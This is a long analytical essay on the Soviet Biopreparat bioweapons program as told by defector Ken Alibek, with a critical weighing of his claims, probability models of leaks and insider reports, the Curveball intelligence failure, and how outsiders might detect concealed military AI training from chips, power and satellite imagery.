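Alibek went to work in Moscow for a Kazakh bank. According to Alibek and Handelman, his telephones clicked, and a policeman outside his building noted when he came and went. In June 1992 the Kazakh defense ministry offered him a general's rank and command of a new "medical-biological directorate", which he took to mean weapons work at Stepnogorsk and elsewhere. He refused. A friend in the KGB then remarked that Alibek would never get permission to go abroad with his family.

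Alibek had kept the business card of Lisa Bronson, a Pentagon official who had escorted the Soviet delegation, and a Russian businesswoman in New York contacted Bronson for him. When he visited New York that September, American officials urged him to stay, but he went back for his wife and three children. The family flew to Kazakhstan as if on holiday, returned to Moscow for one night and left on a morning flight. He has kept the rest of the arrangements secret to protect the people who helped.

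Alibek's departure was less clearly a defection than Pasechnik's, because he had already resigned and the state he had sworn to serve no longer existed. When Kalinin called him a traitor, Alibek answered that he had betrayed nobody. He later wrote that his real betrayal had been to break his oath as a doctor by making weapons. But he left in secret, expecting to tell the Americans everything he knew, and he called his departure "my defection" when he spoke to Congress in 1998.

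### The debriefing

For about a year, Alibek drove nearly every weekday morning to an office building in Virginia, where officials from the intelligence agencies and several government departments questioned him. The formal sessions ended in late 1993. They were closer to an academic seminar than to the intrigue he had expected. His questioners mainly wanted to know which stocks, laboratories and production lines Russia had shut down. When he raised strategic questions, one defense analyst told him they were interested only in what he knew, "not what you think could happen".

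Patrick joined the debriefing after two months. He had directed weapons development at Fort Detrick until 1969, so he could test technical answers that most officials had to take on trust. He told NOVA that on the way to their first meeting, at a safe house, his car circled Washington several times in case anyone was following. He gave Alibek a business card with a skull and crossbones, and Alibek laughed. Alibek was also testing Patrick, because he still wasn't certain the American program had ended. He soon decided that Patrick knew the work firsthand.

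When Patrick heard the production figures, he put his head down on the table. He recalled that the Americans had known "absolutely nothing" about the Soviet program. Patrick, who had retired from Fort Detrick, may have known nothing, but the government knew something, because Pasechnik had been talking for three years by then and American experts had toured four Biopreparat institutes.

Alibek and Patrick wrote a secret history of the Soviet and American programs and noticed that Soviet scientists had often taken up the same work as the Americans within a year or so. Alibek inferred that Moscow had an informer in the American laboratories, and Patrick found the evidence compelling. Leitenberg offers a simpler explanation for at least some of the resemblance: the United States published a great deal about its program, including designs for its small bombs.

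### What he added to Pasechnik's account

Pasechnik knew the research institutes best. Alibek could also describe the factories, and he named four plants for producing anthrax weapons, at Kurgan, Penza, Stepnogorsk and Sverdlovsk, the last of which belonged to the Ministry of Defense. He also knew something about the military's stockpiles, and told Frontline that one military site held about 20 tons of plague and another about 20 tons of smallpox.

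Alibek's account of wartime plans agreed with Pasechnik's on the main point. He told Congress that Soviet doctrine excluded biological weapons from the battlefield, reserving the mostly lethal ones for distant countries such as the United States and the mostly incapacitating ones for targets well behind the front. He was less certain about particular targets. In the Frontline interview he said "we can assume" that they included New York, Los Angeles and Chicago, while in his memoir he wrote that those cities and Seattle came up in meetings.

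### The public claims

The American government did not announce Alibek's arrival, and his name stayed out of the press for more than five years. He began speaking publicly in 1998, in a newspaper interview and before Congress, and published his memoir, *Biohazard*, in 1999. The records of his debriefing are still secret, so outsiders cannot compare most of his public statements with what he told officials in 1992 and 1993, though the missile claim is an important exception.

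| Claim | Supporting evidence | Contrary evidence | Present standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat was a civilian cover for weapons work | Pasechnik's account; Russia's 1992 declaration; the Stepnogorsk plant | denials by Russian officers | established |
| More than 60,000 people worked in the program | Leitenberg and Zilinskas's figure of 65,000 | older estimate of 25,000 to 32,000; sources not fully independent | right scale, uncertain count |
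| The military stored hundreds of tons of agents, and the plants could make many hundreds more each year | Central Committee papers on destroying stockpiles; size of Stepnogorsk | no foreign inspection of the stores; Yevstigneyev's denial | stockpile and large capacity credible, tonnages unverified |
| Stepnogorsk could make 300 tons of anthrax in 250 days | fermenters, filling lines and bunkers | plant never ran at full capacity; some published figures imply less | purpose established, capacity an estimate |
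| Soviet leaders decided in 1988 to put biological warheads on SS-18 missiles | earlier development work on such a warhead | absent from the debriefings; American intelligence did not believe it | no good evidence of a finished weapon |
| Scientists combined smallpox with other viruses | published experiments on a related virus | skepticism of American specialists; Alibek's own doubts | research real, weapon unproven |
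| Weapons work continued after 1992 | closed military laboratories; American accusations | Russian denials; conversion of civilian sites | unresolved for the military sites |

The dispute over the program's size is partly about whom to count. Alibek said in 1998 that over 60,000 people "were involved" in developing and producing the weapons. In *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek*, his October 1999 statement to Congress, he changed this to "involved to varying degrees". The second version is better, because few employees officially knew about the offensive work. *Issues in Science and Technology* counts 47 sites outside the military, slightly more than the 40 Alibek gave for Biopreparat alone.

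### Stepnogorsk and the tonnage

Alibek's old plant is the best physical test of his account. It stood in Kazakhstan, which became independent in December 1991, so the Russian military could not keep foreigners out. The United States and Kazakhstan began working together on the plant's future in 1994, and in December 1996 they signed a contract to dismantle the weapons equipment. American specialists surveyed the buildings in 1997. The staff had already removed some of the military machinery, but most of the equipment had stood almost untouched for years.

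Bozheyeva and colleagues describe 25 buildings at Stepnogorsk, spread over about two square kilometers. The main production building was six stories high and held ten fermenters of 20,000 liters each. Underground bunkers nearby had concrete walls two meters thick. Some were for filling and sealing small bombs and others were for cold storage, and a railway line ran up to them. Another building contained a steel chamber for testing munitions on animals. A drug company might own the fermenters, but it would have no use for the bomb-filling lines. Stepnogorsk is therefore much stronger evidence of a weapons purpose than anything the British and American team saw in 1991.

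The plant's capacity is less certain. Alibek told NOVA that it could make 300 tons of anthrax in 250 days, and that he was disappointed because he had hoped for 1,000. Bozheyeva and colleagues cite Western experts who estimated 300 tons in ten months, but those experts may have got the figure from him. Bozheyeva and colleagues also report that one three-day production cycle yielded 1.5 tons, which would come to about 150 tons in ten months unless the cycles overlapped. Patrick reckoned that at 300 tons this one plant would have outproduced the United States by 300 to 1, so even half that would have been enormous by American standards.

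None of these figures describes what Stepnogorsk produced, because the Soviet government built it for a war that never came. The plant's funding fell in 1990. An elderly general had warned Alibek at the start that the "mountain of metal" would never do what its planners wanted, and nobody ever fully tested whether he was right.

The stockpile is harder to judge because it lay at military sites that no foreigner has inspected. Alibek and Handelman complain that some leading Western scientists thought it impossible to store enough of an agent for strategic use. The cold-storage bunkers at Stepnogorsk suggest that Soviet planners thought it was possible. Yevstigneyev went further than the Western skeptics, telling a Russian newspaper in 1998 that the Sverdlovsk laboratory had held only a few ampoules of anthrax in 1979, for testing vaccines. His denial is hard to believe, since Central Committee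 officials were discussing the destruction of weapons stockpiles in 1986.

Those papers support the existence of a stockpile but not Alibek's tonnages. When Frontline asked him for a total, he said nobody had calculated it that way and gave a range of "dozens or even hundreds" of tons. He has also been inconsistent about when the stocks were destroyed. He told Frontline that the military destroyed them at the end of the 1980s, but in his 1998 testimony he listed their destruction among the cuts that followed Yeltsin's 1992 decree. Leitenberg dates the destruction to between 1989 and 1991.

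### The SS-18 missiles

The first chapter of *Biohazard* describes a meeting at army headquarters in the winter of 1988. Lebedinsky told Alibek that the leadership had decided to arm SS-18s, intercontinental missiles with ten warheads each, with biological agents. Three colonels from a General Staff unit asked how long preparation would take. Alibek calculated that the plants would need ten to fourteen days to produce enough anthrax. He wrote that nobody had considered using the SS-18 for this before.

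Leitenberg found that Alibek had not mentioned the SS-18 in his debriefings, and that American intelligence agencies did not believe a biologically armed version existed. He also disputes Alibek's history of the weapon, saying that work on a biological warhead for the SS-18 began in the 1970s, stalled, and was never finished. The only relevant intercontinental missile test he accepts used an older missile, the SS-11, between 1974 and 1979. Carus reports that the history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas also concludes that no biological warhead for an intercontinental missile ever entered service.

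Alibek's accounts of the plans to put biological agents on missiles differ. CBS News reported him as saying in 1998 that in the early 1980s crews could have mounted the agents on intercontinental missiles at several days' notice. In his memoir a year later, he wrote that planners raised the idea for the SS-18 in 1988, with a delay of up to two weeks. He also wrote that scientists had adapted single-warhead missiles by the 1970s, so the two accounts may concern different missiles. His October 1999 statement to Congress did not mention the SS-18, but it was mainly about American defenses and the spread of weapons to other countries.

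Alibek says his questioners had no interest in strategy, so they may never have asked about missiles. But the sessions went on for a year, and he could easily have volunteered what he knew, or believed he knew, about a plan to fire biological warheads at American cities. Carus finds it hard to believe that such a massive program had only the two simple weapons historians can describe, a small bomb and an aircraft sprayer, which lends Alibek some indirect support.

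The meeting may well have happened. Military planners could have asked a production expert for an estimate without having a working warhead, and Alibek might not have known whether they had one. He wrote that he had never before met anyone from the colonels' unit, and that Biopreparat paid little attention to how the military would deliver its weapons. The meeting would not show that the Soviet Union had biological SS-18s ready for war, and the evidence is against that claim. Smithson was still repeating it in 2025.

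### Combined viruses

Alibek says that in 1989 he approved money for a project at Vector to combine smallpox with other viruses. The scientists began with a harmless relative of smallpox, and by his account they succeeded with it in the spring of 1990. Leitenberg also lists this project, under the code name Chimera. Vector's staff later published similar experiments and described them as basic research or steps toward vaccines.

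It is unclear whether Soviet scientists ever made a combined strain from smallpox itself. Alibek told Congress in 1998 that they had done so in the late 1980s. But in his memoir he writes that the team started on smallpox only after its success in 1990, that he doubted it would work, and that he then lost track of the project. He adds that he has "no way of knowing" whether anyone has combined smallpox and Ebola. Peter Jahrling, an Army virologist who attended some of the early debriefings, called the idea "sheer fantasy". Other scientists asked why anyone would want such a weapon when either virus was deadly enough alone. Alibek answered that weapons developers have never stopped at what was good enough.

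Alibek's claims about altered bacteria have held up better. According to the Bangor Daily News, Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe a largely successful effort to make drug-resistant strains.

### Work after 1992

After Alibek left Biopreparat, he had no inside access. His evidence that work was continuing came from scientific journals, Russian newspapers and conversations with former colleagues. He had helped plan the cover story for Vector's smallpox research, so when Russia moved its official smallpox collection to Vector in 1994 and the institute published work on related viruses, he recognized steps from that plan.

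But Alibek and his colleagues had chosen those steps because each had a lawful explanation, so an institute that had turned to honest research might have taken them too. His debriefers told him that he could not infer intentions from the nature of the research. He conceded to Congress that defensive work could explain every study he had seen, and that he could not be completely certain of the Russian government's intent. He had been less careful in the newspaper interview that year. According to CBS News, he said of the Russians that "they continue to do research to develop new biological agents".

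He also quoted the general in charge of the Sverdlovsk compound, who said in 1997 that his staff were rebuilding what had been destroyed there between 1986 and 1989. Alibek told Congress that in those years the Soviets had dismantled much of the site's capacity to produce anthrax. The general's remark is suspicious, but he did not say what the new factory would make. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, writes that most observers believe Russia still has an active program, although Russia admits to none. This remains a suspicion for the closed military laboratories, and Alibek's knowledge of them is more than thirty years old.

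### Firsthand knowledge and hearsay

Alibek was most reliable about the plant and the organization he had run. American visitors could see the equipment at Stepnogorsk, and other insiders have confirmed the outline of Biopreparat. He was less reliable about the military's missiles and stockpiles, which he knew from meetings and reports, and least reliable about events he took no part in.

Alibek told Congress that Soviet forces had very likely used a biological weapon against German troops in 1942, eight years before he was born. He based this on his own analysis of an outbreak, and Leitenberg rejects the allegation as spurious. Alibek also believes that Soviet forces used disease against guerrillas in Afghanistan. His main source was an officer of the Fifteenth Directorate, who casually mentioned an operation that Alibek had known nothing about.

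Alibek had heard that several weapons scientists had gone to Iraq and North Korea, and a former colleague told him that five were in Iran. The Iran rumor was partly right. Leitenberg identified about ten or twelve scientists who went there, but roughly half were on short contracts and none came from the four main Biopreparat institutes. Alibek also said there was no doubt that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, but no biological weapons turned up in Iraq after the 2003 invasion.

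### Money, audience and his replies

Alibek's income in the United States depended on what he knew about biological weapons, and a frightening account of the Soviet program helped both his book and his business. He testified in 1998 as a program manager at Battelle, a research organization, and in 1999 as chief scientist of a company called Hadron. In his 1999 testimony he urged Congress to put more resources into treatments that would work against many agents at once, and he later ran his own company in that field. A dietary supplement for the immune system also went on sale online under his name.

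Alibek's audience had also changed. His debriefers could question him for months and bring in a specialist like Patrick, whereas readers of a memoir could not check his account of a conversation between five men in a soundproof room. That may be why the missile story, which his debriefers had apparently never heard, appears in the first chapter of a book for the general public.

Money doesn't fully explain Alibek's claims. He had a financial interest from the start, because the Americans had offered him paid consulting work before he left Russia. His claims also didn't simply grow with his audience. He described the program's workforce more carefully in 1999 than in 1998, and his memoir is more cautious about combined viruses than his testimony.

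Alibek said he wrote because Western scientists underestimated these weapons and public ignorance would make an attack worse. He says he turned away approaches from South Korea and from people connected with the French and Israeli governments, although the work would have paid well. Alibek and Handelman also report that American officials warned him against speaking too bluntly about Russia. One of them conceded there might be "questionable activities" there but said diplomacy required silence for the moment. American officials' public silence about his claims therefore did not always mean they disbelieved them.

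## How often insiders come forward and how much their word proves

Pasechnik defected sixteen years after the Soviet government founded Biopreparat. An insider from another government's secret weapons program might defect sooner, later or never, and the first person to come forward might be lying. Elementary probability gives rough estimates of how long it is likely to take for an insider to come forward and how much to believe that person.

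### The waiting time

Suppose n people know a secret, and each independently has the same small chance r of reporting it in any year. Over t years, the expected number of reports is r × n × t. The chance that nobody reports is e^(−rnt), where e is about 2.718, so the chance of at least one report is 1 − e^(−rnt).

Smithson estimates that about 30,000 of Biopreparat's staff worked on weapons, and one senior figure defected in 16 years. That is one defection in 480,000 person-years, or about 2 per million people per year. At that rate, the Soviet government had a 27% chance of losing a senior insider in the first five years and a 15% chance of losing none in thirty years.

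Most of the 30,000 knew too little about the program to reveal it. If only 100 people had an overview, the same single defection gives a rate of 1 in 1,600 per year. The 100 is an assumption, but probably the right order of magnitude. At Vector, 30 of the 4,200 employees officially knew that the work was offensive. The same share of 30,000 would be about 210 people, and some of them would have known only about their own institute.

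Both rates fit the Soviet program equally well but give very different predictions for a program with another structure. For a program with 3,000 staff, 100 of whom had an overview, the rate based on all staff would predict one senior defector every 160 years, while the rate based on people with an overview would predict one every 16 years.

Each rate is also very uncertain because it is based on a single event. If the true rate had been 40 times lower than estimated, the chance of a defection within 16 years would have been 1 in 40. If it had been 3.7 times higher, the chance of going 16 years without one would also have been 1 in 40. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 1 in 19 million to 1 in 130,000 for the staff-based rate, and from about 1 in 63,000 to 1 in 430 for the 100 people with an overview.

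Even these wide intervals depend on a constant rate, but the Soviet rate varied. For most of the period, hardly any weapons scientists could travel abroad. In the three years after Pasechnik left, as the Soviet Union loosened its controls and then collapsed, at least two more insiders followed him, including Alibek. That is roughly ten times the earlier rate.

A defection rate from one country may also be wrong for another. Iraq restarted its biological weapons program in 1983 and, by Smithson's estimate, employed about 500 scientists, engineers and technicians in it. The Soviet rate based on staff numbers would give about a 1% chance of a senior defection within 12 years. The Soviet rate based on the number of people with an overview of the program would give about 7%, if ten people in Iraq had one, which is again an assumption. But in August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law,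 who had directed the program, fled to Jordan.

Insiders are not always the first to provide evidence of a concealed program. Earlier in the year Kamel defected, UN inspectors confronted Iraqi officials with evidence that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its civilian laboratories could use, according to *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a 2005 report by an American presidential commission. The import records helped to force a partial admission before he defected.

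### Grimes's leak model

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a similar model to ask whether a large conspiracy, such as a faked moon landing, could stay secret. He took his rates from three American secrets that employees had exposed: the National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left African-American men with syphilis untreated; and the misleading forensic evidence produced by the FBI's laboratory. For each, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached 50% by the time the secret came out, and calculated the yearly rate per person from that. The last row of the table applies his method to Biopreparat.

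| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Yearly rate per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |
| Biopreparat | 30,000 | 16 | 1.5 in a million |

Biopreparat has the lowest leak rate, as one might expect in a state with censors, closed cities and travel bans. But the head counts are very rough. For the NSA, Grimes used the agency's whole staff, which Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, mocks as counting everyone "from director down to janitor". Grimes knew that far fewer people were probably aware of the program, but he chose high numbers because they produce low leak rates, which make secrets look easier to keep.

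The FBI's rate is about 60 times the NSA's, perhaps partly because a larger share of the 500 people counted at the FBI were in a position to know. Applied to only 100 people in Biopreparat, Grimes's method gives about 1 in 2,300 per year, not far from the FBI's 1 in 4,100. This suggests that the number of people who understand a secret predicts exposure better than the total number of employees, though two cases and an assumed head count are weak evidence.

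Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, also objects to the payroll figures and to the assumption that a single leak is enough to expose a secret. Before Snowden, a telephone company technician and two NSA employees had disclosed parts of the surveillance, and little happened. Snowden succeeded because he brought documents. Hagen also argues that Grimes should have dated the Tuskegee secret from 1932, when the doctors began deceiving the men, rather than from 1947, after penicillin had become available. The earlier date makes the duration 40 years and lowers the Tuskegee rate to 2.6 in a million.

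The Soviet rate also leaves out other leaks, because it counts only people who came forward with enough knowledge to convince a government. Émigrés were talking about an accident at Sverdlovsk within months, but their reports did not expose Biopreparat.

Grimes's original formula also contained a mathematical error that made the total chance of exposure fall as the conspirators died. Robbins points out that an exposed secret cannot become secret again. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk year by year. The change does not affect his three rates, which assume a constant number of people.

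### The programs that nobody exposed

All four secrets in the table eventually came out, which biases the rates upward. Grimes concedes that his choice of cases may have done this, but thinks his generous counts of the people involved more than offset it. Hagen, following the philosopher David Coady, replies that nobody can know what share of conspiracies fail, because nobody can list the ones that are still secret.

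The bias could be large. Suppose nine other programs as big as Biopreparat had each run for 16 years without losing a senior insider, and the outside world had never heard of them. The ten programs together would have had one defection in 4.8 million person-years, so the true rate would be about 0.2 per million person-years, a tenth of the Soviet estimate. Nobody has evidence of nine such programs, but the estimate would be the same whether or not they existed.

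The known cases are also unusual because the Soviet Union collapsed, and Iraq lost a war and had to admit inspectors. A state that has avoided collapse and defeat is more likely to have kept its secret. Honest insiders whom nobody believed are also missing from the record, unless other evidence later proved them right.

### What a report proves

When an insider comes forward, an analyst can use Bayesian updating to decide how far to change their mind. They take the odds they gave the program's existence before hearing the account and multiply them by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the account is if the program exists than if it does not.

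Suppose that analysts put the chance of a secret program at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. An insider then describes the program, and they judge this report nine times as likely if the program is real as if it is not. The odds become 9 to 4, or 69%. Next, an inspector finds a piece of equipment that the insider described, which is five times as likely if the program is real. The odds rise to 45 to 4, or 92%. In this invented example, a moderately reliable witness and one good check are enough to turn a suspicion into a strong case.

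The second step works only if the check is independent. If the detail comes from another émigré who heard it from the first, he would repeat it whether or not it was true. His repetition then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 69%. An analyst who mistook three such repetitions for separate confirmations, each with a ratio of 5, would raise the probability to 99.6%.

A true detail can also prove very little. An informant who correctly describes the layout of a factory has probably been there, but he could have learned it in an ordinary job. The test chambers that the British and American team saw in 1991 were better evidence, because Pasechnik could not have put them there.

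Failed checks also have to count, because an analyst who explains every failure as clever concealment is no longer testing the report. Suppose the equipment would turn up in 50% of inspections if the program existed and in 10% if it did not, which gives the ratio of 5. The inspector would then find nothing in 50% of inspections if the program existed and in 90% if it did not, so finding nothing lowers the probability from 69% to 56%.

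### Curveball

American intelligence made most of these mistakes with an Iraqi émigré it called Curveball, whose real name was Rafid Ahmed Alwan (National Security Archive, 2007). He was a chemical engineer who told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. In October 2002, the American agencies declared with "high confidence" in a joint estimate that Iraq had biological weapons, and they relied mainly on him for the claim about mobile production. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no mobile program and concluded that two captured trailers, which the CIA had called probable germ factories, were for making hydrogen.

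The German service refused to let the Americans question Curveball, saying that he would not speak to Americans, and told them several times that he spoke no English. One American official did meet him in May 2000, to check him for signs of exposure to a biological agent. The result was inconclusive, but the official noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover. The CIA could not interview him until March 2004.

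Nobody checked Curveball properly in the meantime. The Defense HUMINT Service, the Pentagon agency that circulated his reports, considered itself only a "conduit" and left the checking to analysts. They could judge whether his laboratories were technically plausible, but not whether he had worked where he said. The commission calls this a major failure. Curveball said his office in Iraq had started the secret project in 1995, but his former supervisors told American investigators after the war that he had lost his job there that year. He also said he was present in 1998 when an accident killed 12 workers, but according to travel records, he was outside Iraq at the time.

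Defense HUMINT issued almost 100 reports from Curveball between January 2000 and September 2001. The October 2002 estimate attributed its judgment on mobile laboratories to "multiple sensitive sources", but each source other than Curveball had supplied only one report. One of them later recanted. Defense HUMINT had declared another a fabricator in May 2002, but it failed to recall his report, and analysts were using it again by July. The commission observes that repeated reports on one topic in the president's daily briefing also look like confirmation, even when they all come from the same person.

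Some of the other support for Curveball's account was no more independent. A CIA memorandum of December 2002 said that American contractors had confirmed and replicated his design, and added that "it works". *Further Information Regarding US Government Attribution of a Mobile Biological Production Capacity* (Leitenberg, 2006) concludes that the contractors had apparently only made drawings. They worked from what the CIA and its contractor had specified such a vehicle would need, so the drawings could not confirm what Curveball had seen. A CIA officer who distrusted him similarly objected that the satellite evidence showed he had been to a place, but not that he knew of any weapons work there.

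Satellite images contradicted Curveball's account by showing a wall across the path that the mobile laboratories supposedly took in and out of one site. Two foreign intelligence services pointed this out in 2001, but American analysts set the problem aside and suggested that the wall might be a temporary structure built to deceive them. When the CIA finally interviewed Curveball, he could not explain the wall. The agency formally withdrew his reports in May 2004 and thought he had probably lied to get permanent asylum.

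It is disputed how much of the falsehood came from Curveball himself. In the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*, German officials said that he never claimed to have made germ weapons or to have seen anyone else do so, and that Washington exaggerated his account. This is hard to reconcile with his story of the fatal accident, which he said happened during a production run. The Germans also had a reason to shift the blame. But a German representative had privately warned a CIA division chief in autumn 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator. The warning did not reach Colin Powell, the secretary of state, who used Curveball's claims in his speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003. The division chief said he had raised the problem with the CIA's director, George Tenet, and Tenet's deputy, John McLaughlin. Tenet denied that they had discussed Curveball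 at all, and McLaughlin denied that the division chief had told him Curveball might be a fabricator.

### Whether the Soviet surprise made analysts readier to believe

Pasechnik and Alibek had shown the same agencies that a state could hide a huge biological weapons program in civilian industry. That experience may have made the next story of hidden laboratories easier to accept. Richard Kerr, a former senior CIA official, told the Los Angeles Times (2004) that the agency believed Iraq was hiding weapons work in civilian chemical and pharmaceutical plants, so Curveball's account "made a lot of sense". The two programs had also had some contact. Smithson reports that in 1995 Iraq negotiated with a former deputy director of Biopreparat to buy two large fermentation lines, though Russia did not grant an export license.

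But Iraq's own record is enough to explain the analysts' attitude, and the commission cites it as the cause. After the 1991 Gulf War, the agencies discovered that they had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear program, and in 1995 they learned the same about its biological weapons. The Soviet case may have reinforced these lessons, but there is no direct evidence that it affected how anyone judged Curveball.

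After such surprises, analysts could reasonably have started from a higher probability. If they had started from even odds instead of 1 to 4, a report with a likelihood ratio of 9 would have brought them to 90%. But a report from a man whom nobody had vetted and they could not question might have had a ratio of only 2, which would have brought them to 67%, well short of "high confidence".

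## What technical means can show about concealed military AI work

Technical means could check an insider's account of a secret AI project more easily than they could check one about Biopreparat, because training an advanced AI system takes thousands of specialized chips, which need buildings, electricity and cooling. But the amount of hardware required for a given capability shrinks every year, and a data center looks the same from outside whether its use is civilian or military.

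An AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights by running large amounts of data through the model. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes, measured in operations such as a single multiplication or addition. After training, anyone with a copy of the weights can use the model on far fewer chips than training required. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight.

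### What outsiders can and cannot observe

A state hiding an AI project from rivals or from the monitors of an agreement would first need chips. Only a few companies make the most advanced ones, so large purchases leave records with manufacturers, shippers and banks. A big project also needs a building with a heavy power supply, backup generators and rows of cooling units, all of which satellites can photograph. Foreign agencies might intercept communications among the project's staff. If the project produces a weapon, such as a drone that picks its own targets, the military will probably have to test it outdoors.

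None of these traces shows what a training run is for. A general-purpose model that can write software for a company can also help an army plan operations, and its developers may not decide on all its uses until after training. The use of a finished model is even harder to observe. Its weights fit on a few ordinary disks, so a military unit can copy them to computers it already has and test planning software in simulations.

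In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers AI research harder to detect than earlier secret weapons programs, because chips and data centers are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint and it needs relatively few chips. Scher cites an investigation which found that about half of the new methods behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher calls a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable". However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so testing discoveries properly would require more chips and make a secret project easier to find.

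### The chips and power for one training run

A state would need about 32,000 H100 chips to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, roughly the scale of a leading model in 2026, in 90 days. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at a precision commonly used for training, but it spends much of its time waiting for data, so 4×10^14 useful operations per second is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, each chip would complete about 3.1×10^21 operations in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including a share of the power for the servers and network, the chips would draw about 45 megawatts.

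Fewer chips would be needed if they were newer. According to Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, one Nvidia B200 or B300 has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, so about 13,000 would be enough. Assuming each chip and its supporting equipment drew 2 kilowatts, the site would need 26 megawatts. A state that relied on Huawei's Ascend 910C, which Cottier and Bye rate at 0.76 of an H100, would need about 42,000 chips and more power than in the original example.

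Any of these projects would be large for a single building but tiny compared with the world's supply of AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s. The 32,000 in the example are about 0.16% of that.

The hardware needed for the same result also falls over time as developers find more efficient methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 standard tests into a single capability scale, and then assumed that capability C depends on training compute F as follows:

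C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much additional compute helps, and b measures the quality of the training methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta models, because the models within each family differed in size but shared the same methods. Their estimates of k averaged 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

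After two years at that rate, the run in the example would need 1/36 as much compute. That is about 900 H100s drawing just over one megawatt, or about 360 of the newer Nvidia chips. But the estimate is very uncertain. The three model families gave different values of k, and the full range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year. The next table applies several of these rates to the original 32,000 chips.

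| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | H100s needed after two years | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | low end of the range | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| fourfold | LLaMA 2 models | 2,000 | 2.8 megawatts |
| sixfold | average of three families | 900 | 1.3 megawatts |
| twentyfold | LLaMA 3.1 models | 80 | 0.1 megawatts |
| fiftyfold | high end of the range | 13 | 0.02 megawatts |

Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the twentyfold figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. They also assumed that better methods save the same proportion of compute in small and large runs, which they did not have enough data to test.

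Staff on the 900-chip project would need to know the new methods, which leading companies may keep secret, and the project would only match a capability that others had reached two years before. A rival still using 32,000 chips could have moved well ahead. Whether the lag matters depends on the military task. A model two years behind may be good enough for sorting reconnaissance images but not for defending a network against the newest models.

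### Measuring Huawei's data center at Horinger

Outsiders can learn a lot about a large site from commercial satellite images. Cottier and Bye of Epoch AI, an American research group, used them to study the cooling equipment at a campus that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, has built at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The northern zone had few cooling towers, so its buildings probably do not hold powerful AI chips, which give off far more heat than ordinary servers. In the other two zones, they found four apparently complete buildings with dense rows of cooling units. They estimated from the type, size and number of these units that the buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

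The images also helped show which buildings were running. Moving fans left colored "ghosts" in some pictures, and another showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. Three of the four buildings were apparently running by August 2026. To estimate how many chips were inside them, Cottier and Bye used figures for Huawei's chip sales and assumed a four-month delay between sale and use. They arrived at about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Their 90% interval is 36,000 to 141,000. The central figure is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world.

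Huawei and the local authorities were not hiding the campus, and the estimate relies on information they released. *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI's timeline of the construction, notes that an official ceremony marked the start of land clearing in October 2023 and that the local government later announced a completion filing for one building. Epoch AI also lowered its power estimates because only about 76% of the area's server racks were reportedly in use, a figure that satellites could not have supplied.

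A state with a secret project would publish none of this, but analysts would still have the images and plenty of time to study them. At Horinger, 20 months passed between the start of land clearing and the first sign of a working building. The type of chip would be harder to establish, and estimates of computing capacity depend on it. Epoch AI estimates that the three working buildings use 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100's worth of capacity. If the chips were H100s, at 1.4 kilowatts each, the same power would support about 121,000 of them, or about 50% more capacity.

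This uncertainty is large compared with the computing needs of a single military project. The gap between the low and high estimates for Horinger equals 105,000 H100s, more than three times the number needed for the run of 10^26 operations. At the central estimate of 81,000 H100s, the three buildings could finish that run in about 36 days. Nothing suggests that Huawei has done such work for the Chinese military at Horinger, and the campus probably serves many kinds of customers. But the cooling towers would look the same if an army hired the campus for five weeks.

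Counting buildings in one country can also miss computing capacity that its companies use abroad. According to ServerNews, a Russian trade site citing the South China Morning Post, China's remote access to foreign cloud services equals about 1 million H100s in 2026 and will reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Rented capacity is less attractive for a secret project, because the foreign company keeps customer records and could be legally required to hand them over.

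### Anthropic's disclosure

Estimating the compute used to train a particular model is harder than estimating the capacity of a building. In December 2026, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes the lower compute use to rapid improvement in methods.

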